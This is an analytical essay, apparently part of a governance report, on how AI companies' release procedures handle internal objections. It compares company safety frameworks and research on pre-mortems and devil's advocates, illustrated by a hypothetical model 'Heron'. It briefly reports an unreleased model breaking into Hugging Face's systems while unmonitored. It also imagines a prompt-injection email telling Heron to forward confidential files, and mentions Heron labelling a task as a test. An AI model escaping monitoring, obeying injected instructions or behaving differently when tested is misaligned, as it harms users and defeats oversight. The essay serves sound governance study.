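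Many deployments will get less scrutiny than this sequence suggests. OpenAI expects most to reuse safeguards from earlier deployments and need little new testing. Its framework covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in ability and the company notices it. The September reviewer who pointed out that Heron had changed since its July tests was worried about this problem.

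### Who decides at OpenAI

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI adds that its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group taking part, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The group cannot stop a release by voting against it or by failing to reach a conclusion.

This rule is defensible because a committee that could block decisions by delaying them might hold up an urgent repair, and because it is clear who was responsible if a release goes badly. But the rule has no conditions, even though OpenAI has a separate fast-track review for emergencies. A chief executive two weeks from launch could skip the group because its questions were inconvenient. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning and to publish its own reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to disclose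 when leadership has skipped or overruled the group.

The group also does not answer to anyone other than the decision-maker. Leadership appoints its members and chair. Members serve for one year and leadership can reappoint them, so someone who objects to one launch may be gone before the next. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. If four members think Heron's safeguards are inadequate and the chair disagrees, the framework does not require the four members' view to be sent to the chief executive with the recommendation. Anthropic's procedure is better for dissenters in this respect, because the internal feedback itself goes to the people who decide.

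OpenAI's board has more power than the Safety Advisory Group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. But the board does not have to review a release beforehand, and a reversal a week after launch would come too late if Heron's weights were already public. Anthropic's policy gives its board no comparable power to reverse an ordinary decision on a risk report, although a company's directors usually have other means of controlling its executives.

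### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for meeting legal obligations in California and under the EU code of practice, contains a firmer rule for a single release. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

A critic whose concern is too small or too political for the older *Preparedness Framework* may be able to raise it under this framework instead. Severe harm here includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. This framework also covers manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the *Preparedness Framework* leaves to other policies.

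But the decision-maker stays the same. For details of who approves a deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that names the chief executive. The main addition is that the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, oversees these risks for EU purposes.

The EU code also requires the company to record what would make its reasoning fail. This may be the most useful part for people who want to challenge the decision. If the company writes that Heron is acceptable because no customer can connect it to payment systems, a support engineer who finds customers doing so can point out that a stated condition has failed, which is much easier than reopening the whole argument. OpenAI has committed to updating its report on a model covered by EU law when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting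 the risk has been materially undermined.

### The rewrite and the dispute over the Preparedness team

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates back to 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds OpenAI had imagined. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to how one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical for cyberattacks.

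The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI was therefore revising its general rules for the most dangerous models while deciding what to do about one of them. People often learn what a rule should contain from the first real case, but revising the rules during that case also makes it harder for a challenger to hold the company to rules it settled in advance.

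One proposal would move formal review much earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Someone could then object to the next stage of training instead of waiting for a finished model. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its safeguards by stage, with isolation during research, monitoring and behavioural tests during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

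OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, a report for the news site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) relays a *Financial Times* story that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added this reply.

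Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. They disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team, so its dissolution is not an established fact. The dispute concerned the people who assess risks, not the Safety Advisory Group, which has a separate role.

The new arrangement could still affect dissent. A biologist inside a research team will see problems early and may find it easier to get them fixed. But someone also has to notice dangers that involve more than one subject, such as a model that is only moderately good at biology but can break into a laboratory's computers. A separate team would have had that job by default. Now it may fall to the head of safety or to the Safety Advisory Group, which would probably see the problem later.

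### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025. They are worth comparing on who makes the decision, although companies revise these documents often.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases. When a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds for misuse, the company can release it generally only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. That version also extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, so a sceptic on the reviewing body needs only to show that the case is incomplete. The same evidence might not be enough at a company where an objector has to show that the model is dangerous.

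Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who receive the test results with a written recommendation. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, gives it to a leadership team, which can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the model. Like OpenAI, both companies separate the people who prepare the evidence from those who approve the release, but both groups work inside the company.

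xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 put more weight on numbers. One of its criteria for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. A limit like this helps a junior employee, who can point to a result of one in ten without having to win an argument about what is acceptable. It helps much less against a poor test. If the requests are easy to recognise as dangerous, a model can meet the limit and still help someone who asks more cleverly.

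### What companies are known to do

A written procedure does not show how often people object or whether anyone listens. There is far less public evidence about practice than about procedure, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step, so they may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also concluded that testing every three months was making teams rush, so it lengthened the interval to six months. The episode is evidence that the company checks its own work and publishes at least some of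 what it finds, but it shows no sign of an objection that stopped a release.

Internal criticism is becoming more important as release decisions depend more on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage. Disagreement among colleagues is more informative in such cases than when a test gives a clear result. If three of a company's ten specialists disagree, for example, a report that gives only the conclusion leaves out something useful to the company.

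Anthropic has also committed to commissioning an outside check roughly once a year on whether it followed its main procedures. This check could confirm that the company collected internal feedback and sent it to the board, but it would not cover whether the feedback was right or whether the executives should have acted on it.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest frontier run on hold. An auditor would look for this kind of documented case, in which evidence of danger changed what the company did before release. But the pause followed a break-in at another company, which is a much stronger prompt than a colleague's doubts.

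The break-in exposed a weakness in how companies choose which models to review. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 per cent more computing. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also relies partly on forecasts to decide whether a model needs review during development. If the forecast is too low, the review may never start, leaving no meeting at which to object. An embedded challenger could help by disputing the forecast, if the company lets someone question which models are chosen for review.

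Companies also differ in when they bring in outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said it had finished all external tests on cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness before broad internal deployment. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and situational awareness includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Another company had completed its external safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Both tested before public release, but at the second company an outside tester's warning about internal use would have arrived after staff had started using the model.

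The following table covers the written procedures only.

| Company | Stage | Who can challenge | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Draft risk report | Staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic | Single launch | Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer's approval; no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive |
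| Anthropic | After the officers approve a risk report | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The officers' decision stands, unless the case leans heavily on competitors; then both bodies must approve |
| OpenAI | Before testing | Safety Advisory Group | The group approves threat models |
| OpenAI | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee, with or without the group |
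| OpenAI | After the decision | Board and its safety committee | Board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Before general release, for models over a threshold | Internal reviewers of the safety case | Internal governance body |
| Microsoft | Before deployment | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta | Before release | Leadership team | Leadership team |
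| xAI | Before deployment | Anyone who can show that a result misses a limit | Results measured against preset limits |

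## Do pre-mortems and advance commitments catch problems early?

Before a company has a model to test, it can gather objections through a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine that the release has already gone wrong and guess what failed. It can also make an advance commitment by writing down which results would make it stop, and it can base these rules on the guesses from the pre-mortem.

### Running a pre-mortem

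In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes a short procedure. The team first hears the plan, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone for a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally not mention for fear of being impolitic. The project manager reads out one reason, each of the others reads a different one, and they continue around the group until they have recorded every reason. Afterwards the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

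In a pre-mortem, the leader asks people to imagine that the project has already failed and to explain why, so they can raise problems without seeming to doubt the project, as they might in an ordinary critique. Klein describes a session about software for planners of military air campaigns. A man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. Having participants write down their reasons alone and then take turns sharing them should also help bring out facts known to only one person, which Stasser and Titus found tend to stay out of the discussion.

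Suppose eight people hold a pre-mortem for Heron in January. The leader asks them to imagine that it is next February and the company has just withdrawn Heron for causing serious harm.

The visiting biologist writes that a beginner used Heron to rescue a pathogen culture that kept dying. Nobody can know in January whether Heron will be able to help with this, so the team plans a test based on the card. In the summer, volunteers without laboratory training will attempt a harmless version of the work, half with Heron and half with only a web search.

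A support manager writes that a customer let Heron read its email, and that a stranger's message contained hidden instructions to forward confidential files. The engineers already know that models can follow such instructions, so they don't need to run a test before acting. They plan to have Heron ask the user before it sends anything to a new address.

The head of testing writes, "We tested one version and shipped another," which is the fault the outside reviewer found in September. The mistake lies in the company's schedule, which no filter would fix, so the team writes a condition for stopping. If anyone trains Heron further after the main safety tests, the company must repeat the tests on the new version and have the results before launch. The head of testing checks this, and the head of product can't waive it alone. Under that rule, the September reviewer would have needed to show only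 that Heron had changed since July, which nobody disputed. The company might also have left time for a second round of tests before it booked the advertising.

Another card describes a rival launching first and the company cutting its testing short. The team could write a rule against that too, but the company would most want to break the rule just when it applied.

Klein's procedure leaves the project manager to decide what to do with the list, and a project manager often has more reason than anyone to protect the schedule. Heron's team could give every card an owner and a deadline, and ask for a written reason whenever it decides to do nothing. But Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems on American national security plans, warn that the results may leak to the press or Congress, and that some participants may use the exercise to water down a plan or to delay it in a futile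 attempt to remove every risk. They therefore worked quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. An AI company's lawyers might prefer that approach, since a list of ways the product could kill people would look bad in court. It would be a poor choice for Heron, though, because a failure that nobody writes down is unlikely to become a test in July. The team could record the tests and conditions without recording who wrote which card.

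### Where the 30 per cent comes from

Pre-mortems owe much of their scientific reputation to Klein's claim that prospective hindsight, or imagining that an event has already happened, improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. He credits a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, varying whether they looked ahead to an event or back on it, and whether the event was certain or only possible. Collins reports in *The premortem* that people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good those reasons were, so their study supports the claim that people list more reasons, but not that they identify them correctly.

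Later accounts stray further from the study. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, a guide for people running the exercise, cites the same research for a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes" when people imagine that an event has already occurred. That figure would describe how often people predict the future correctly, rather than how many explanations they can list.

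If a critique of Heron's plan would produce ten reasons for failure, the 1989 result suggests that a pre-mortem would produce about thirteen. The extra three might include the flaw that later hurts someone, or they might be minor variations on the first ten. Even if Klein's stronger version were correct, early challengers' chance of seeing a serious flaw in the worked model above would rise only from 0.3 to 0.39, short of the 0.42 they needed to match an embedded challenger.

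In the study, the people who treated the outcome as certain wrote the longer lists, so the session leader should tell the team that Heron has failed rather than that it might fail.

### Lower confidence, longer lists and better decisions

Most tests since then have measured how confident people feel. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for locking down during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a pre-mortem, some listed pros and cons, and some listed only cons. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. Listing cons also makes people think about problems, so the larger drop suggests that assuming the plan has failed lowers confidence further. Because Klein invented the technique, other researchers should test it too.

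*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar effect with 53 students and a plan for changing email passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had completely failed lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large (0.81 standard deviations), but with fewer than 20 students in each group, the estimate is very uncertain. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and in a group, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

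Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and these experiments could not show whether the students' plans would have worked. In the 2010 experiment, once the students had thought of solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem. That may have been reasonable if their solutions were good. But Heron's team could list a frightening danger, add an output filter, and feel more reassured than the filter justifies.

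In 2016 Gallop, Willy and Bischoff tested whether a pre-mortem produces a better list of risks than conventional brainstorming. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes using one of the two methods. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at spotting the severe, hard-to-predict problems that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem can find real problems, because the participants resembled the people who would use one at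 work and the panel could compare their answers with what had actually happened. However, the 101 people made up only about 20 teams, and nobody had to carry out the revised plan.

Practitioners are enthusiastic about pre-mortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that the technique draws out risks far more efficiently. Miller, who led an outside team that reviewed American military concepts from 2002 to 2007, recalls on an Atlantic Council page that the team always learned something new from a pre-mortem in a couple of dozen reviews. These reports show that experienced people find the exercise worth repeating, but they can't show how much the same people would have learned from an hour of ordinary criticism.

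There is less evidence about what people do afterwards, and it is mixed. *Premortem light* describes an experiment in which each team of trainee army officers used a quick pre-mortem for half of a course of practical challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the pre-mortem, the teams planned better, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. These findings are more valuable than confidence ratings because they concern actual performance. But the trainees saw within minutes whether a plan worked, whereas Heron's team would wait months.

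The largest of these tests had less encouraging results. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports work with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on 2,345 people, most of whom were predicting basketball or fantasy football results or setting themselves a health goal. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, and made them more likely to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It did not make them more likely to do something to improve their results, such as research or revising a prediction.

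The same habit could plausibly appear at an AI company, although people working alone on a football forecast may behave differently from a team that has to launch a product together. Heron's staff might mostly blame criminals, rivals and careless customers on their cards, and write little about their own tests. The leader could then ask what the company had failed to do about each outside cause.

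A related exercise did improve people's judgement. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a test in which managers answered questions about their company's finances. Half of them also had to give the main reason why their answer might be wrong, and could then change it. They got 62 per cent right, compared with 54 per cent for the others. The two groups were almost equally confident, so measuring only confidence would have missed the benefit. The article warns that such exercises can become a formality, or a game in which managers hide their real concerns to get a budget approved, unless taking part honestly has consequences.

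It also describes a hazard for companies with an existing list of dangers. Managers in the hospitality industry studied a diagram of what could go wrong at a restaurant, with several causes left out. They put the chance that a problem would come from "all other" causes at 7 per cent, when the true figure was 54 per cent. The error shrank as managers added causes of their own, and disappeared once they had added six. An AI developer's safety framework usually names a few categories of danger, and staff who start from that list may assume it covers nearly everything. Heron's leader should probably withhold the framework until everyone has finished writing, and then ask for several more reasons after people think they have run out.

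This evidence is enough to justify a pre-mortem, which takes a morning and may turn up something no one had mentioned. The evidence that pre-mortems change decisions is much weaker, so a company should not count a completed one as a safeguard.

### A threshold as an objection in advance

When a company sets a capability threshold, its staff are objecting in advance to the release of any model that crosses it without stronger safeguards, before they know which model that will be or which customers will be waiting for it. A later objector then has to prove only that the model has crossed the threshold. In the worked model, late review did best once the company was likely enough to act on it. An advance commitment is one way to raise that likelihood without giving any reviewer a veto.

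The rule has to fit the evidence the team will get. Suppose Heron's team decides in January not to launch without stronger safeguards if beginners do better with Heron than with a web search. In July, 9 of the 20 volunteers using Heron succeed, compared with 6 of the 20 using the web. Someone who wants to launch can point out that chance could easily produce such a gap, while someone who wants to wait can reply that Heron's group did better, which meets the rule's condition. If the true success rates were 45 and 30 per cent, the company would need about 160 volunteers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. It could have calculated this in January, when there was still time to recruit them. If it couldn't recruit that many, it could have decided then whether an unclear result would count for or against a launch.

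### Anthropic rewrites its commitments

Anthropic made an advance commitment like this in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

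| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, subject to an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft of the weights by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |
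| Future safety work | Safeguards for two levels ahead, often loosely defined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Explaining the overall risk | No regular report covering all models | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, including against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

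Anthropic argues that it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. The results from Heron's 40 volunteers would have left its developer in the same position.

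Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

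Competition was central to Anthropic's reasoning. Williams and Freund report that the company believed that if it paused and others did not, less responsible developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. They also report that the old policy gave the company a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger huge costs or a pause. It may be easier to describe a risk honestly in a report that doesn't trigger automatic consequences.

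Williams and Freund also give the case against the change. Anthropic's public promise to pause made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and removing it makes such a release more likely. An actual pause would also have been a convincing sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending the release would get the same reaction. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adding anything in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and, in most cases, decides what to leave out of its reports.

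Some critics felt misled, because Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, released well before the commitment disappeared, widened this exception to cover a competitor on track to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

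The timing also looks uncomfortable, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in the same month that it hesitantly judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below a threshold for automating AI research. The new policy removed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job and kept one for a far greater acceleration of research. Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite, so the timing doesn't prove that it changed the thresholds because a model was approaching one, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether it did.

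Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but if informed readers did not expect the company to keep its original promise, people inside the company could not have relied on that promise to stop a launch.

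### How much did the early commitment bind?

The old policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says the policy led it to develop classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and says it added the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is Anthropic's own account, but the safeguards exist, and someone arguing for them in 2025 could have cited a rule that was already two years old.

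Anthropic kept the commitment while doing so was practical. When the company expected the next requirements to be impossible or ruinous to meet, it changed the policy before they took effect, so nobody had to overrule an objector at a launch meeting. An employee who had counted on the promise to pause would have needed to object months earlier, while colleagues were drafting the new version.

A company should be able to correct a bad rule. In 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for what were essentially chatbots, and by 2026 its models could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone. A company has good reason to revise a threshold that turns out to give no clear answer. Learning that competitors will not wait is a different kind of reason, because it means stopping would put the company at a greater disadvantage, but it doesn't make the model any less dangerous. Anthropic gave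 both reasons together, which makes it hard to judge how much each contributed.

Heron's developer could make its commitments firmer by, for example, applying a new version of its stopping conditions only to models it has not yet begun to train. The company would then sometimes have to follow a bad rule for one more release. The rule about repeating tests might delay that release by three weeks. A rule requiring protection against foreign intelligence services could delay it by years, and the chief executive would probably find a way around the rule. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises a company could make regardless of its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability.

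## Does a devil's advocate inside the team help, or only someone who really disagrees?

By June, Heron's developer has a list of fears from January and written conditions for stopping. The model now exists, and the company wants someone inside the team to dispute the test results that arrive every week. It could assign a colleague to argue against release, or look for someone who already believes Heron is unsafe.

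Experiments suggest that an assigned devil's advocate is better than no challenge, but less effective than someone who really disagrees. Assigning the role is easier, though, because any competent colleague can do it and nobody has to admit to doubts.

### Assigned critics and ordinary discussion

Many of the early experiments compared ordinary discussion with two kinds of organised argument. In devil's advocacy, part of the group makes a plan and the rest attack it without having to suggest anything better. In dialectical inquiry, the rest draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Heron's devil's advocate would list everything wrong with the case for launching on 1 October. Dialectical inquiry would need a second team, which might assume that the summer tests had missed something and plan a smaller launch in January.

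Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a strategy problem using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which people talk until they agree. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to work together again. These drawbacks of structured argument matter to an AI company because its release team will soon have another model to test.

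Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups that argued did significantly better than the average of their own members. Arguing seems to have helped them use abilities that a group can otherwise waste.

Charles Schwenk combined the results of research on devil's advocacy in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), his review found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, describes the alternative used in past studies as expert advice without any conflict. A chief executive gets roughly the same from an unchallenged risk report.

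Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and found that devil's advocacy took longer but produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business game in which dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than either alternative and left players more satisfied. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, suspected that biases in the tasks explained some of the earlier contradictions. Heron's developer can probably ignore this dispute, since a devil's advocate requires only one person, not the team needed for a rival plan.

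A more serious doubt is whether the arguing caused the improvement. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) accept that these techniques improve decisions but point out that they also give the meeting a structure. A group that has to state its plan, hear criticism and revise might do better even if the criticism were weak. De Dreu and Weingart's own analysis, which covered teams in general and not only staged debates, found that teams that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform worse. Failing teams may have more to argue about, but a company shouldn't assume that more argument is always better.

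### The same words from someone who means them

A real dissenter and an assigned devil's advocate usually differ in what they say and how hard they press. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), which draws on a book by Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, describes an experiment in which she had both make identical arguments. Participants considered a compensation case and saw arguments that appeared to come from other participants but that the researchers had written beforehand. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also wanted to award a low sum. For some participants, another person, B, agreed as well. For others, B argued for a high sum, either out of real belief or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers separated the participants'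 own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

A devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed, rather than to reconsider the case. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) then tested whether a better kind of devil's advocate could match a real dissenter. Some participants knew that the advocate privately held the assigned position, some knew that the advocate did not, and some weren't told. A real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of these advocates.

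On this evidence, if a manager made an engineer who really believes that Heron is unsafe the official devil's advocate, the label itself would weaken the engineer's objections.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. Suppose Heron's advocate says the trial with beginners was too small. A tester's good answer can't change the advocate's mind, because the advocate never held that view, and both know the exchange will end with the meeting. The team may then go ahead more confidently than before, because it feels that someone has tested its plan.

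These experiments measured the thoughts individuals had after seeing scripted messages. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that reading an opposing opinion may differ from arguing face to face with someone who holds it, so the results may not apply to groups.

### Groups that disagree before they meet

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three people favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers looked at what further information the groups sought, because people tend to ask for material that supports the option they like. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy, and the groups' level of confidence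 helped explain the effect. A team that already agrees that Heron is safe, and has time for one more test, may well pick a test that Heron will pass.

The 2006 experiment measured whether groups chose well. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a puzzle like Stasser and Titus's, in which the best candidate looks mediocre until people pool what they know. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of the file, in which the best candidate had three good and three bad points and each rival had four good and two bad. Each student picked a favourite individually, and the researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

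| Before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one person favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had read the whole file | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement more than tripled the success rate even when everyone was initially wrong, although the difference was only just statistically significant. When one person supported the right answer, the rate rose to 62 per cent, even though that person had no more information than the others and couldn't have proved the answer alone.

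Videotapes of the discussions suggest why. Groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54 per cent of the facts, while groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent. Groups that disagreed also spent less of their time repeating facts that everyone knew or that suited the speaker. In one of the groups that agreed, the members announced their preferences, found that they matched, and finished without anyone mentioning a single fact. Longer discussion is probably not enough by itself, since Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite other experiments in which groups discussed more without choosing better.

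A mistaken challenger could therefore still help Heron's team. Suppose the challenger is convinced, wrongly, that Heron leaks customers' data. To answer, the testers reopen the summer's logs, and one tester mentions the written reasoning in which Heron labelled a task as a test. That problem is more important than the supposed leak, and nobody had been arguing about it.

Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit when they split groups between two wrong answers. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues have a persuasive explanation. Stasser and Titus handed out facts meant to make people disagree, but at most 27 per cent of the groups had the intended pattern of preferences. The 2006 experiment instead sorted people by their actual preferences. Stasser and Titus also set two people against two, which may work differently from one against two.

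In an experiment that Brodbeck and others published in 2002, however, groups with one dissenter solved a similar puzzle only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for groups whose three members all wanted different candidates. In the 2006 experiment, both kinds of group succeeded about 44 per cent of the time. Part of the gap in 2002 arose because groups with three different favourites always included someone who favoured the right candidate. The facts in the 2002 puzzle also favoured the best candidate less clearly, so groups may have needed more discussion to find it. If so, one challenger might be enough to expose an obvious flaw in Heron's tests but not a subtle one.

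### How a release committee differs

The students in the 2006 experiment had about 100 minutes and a chance of winning a CD voucher. The experimenter told them that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them knew something the others did not. Nobody tells a release committee that a right answer exists, or that a colleague has information the others lack. Committee members also know who decides their promotions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that people in organisations often keep their differing views to themselves, in which case their disagreement can't help the group.

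In other ways a committee should do better. Its members know the subject, have weeks to think, and can bring their notes, whereas the students had to work from memory. Nor were all the participants in this research students. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and the 2002 experiment used employees and managers. In a company, real disagreement could plausibly still work better than an advocate, and an advocate better than nothing, but the percentages are much less likely to hold.

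Heron's developer could act on the ranking with little effort. Before the September committee meets, someone could ask each tester and engineer in private whether they would launch, then make sure the committee includes at least one person who would not. If everyone would launch, an assigned devil's advocate is a reasonable substitute.

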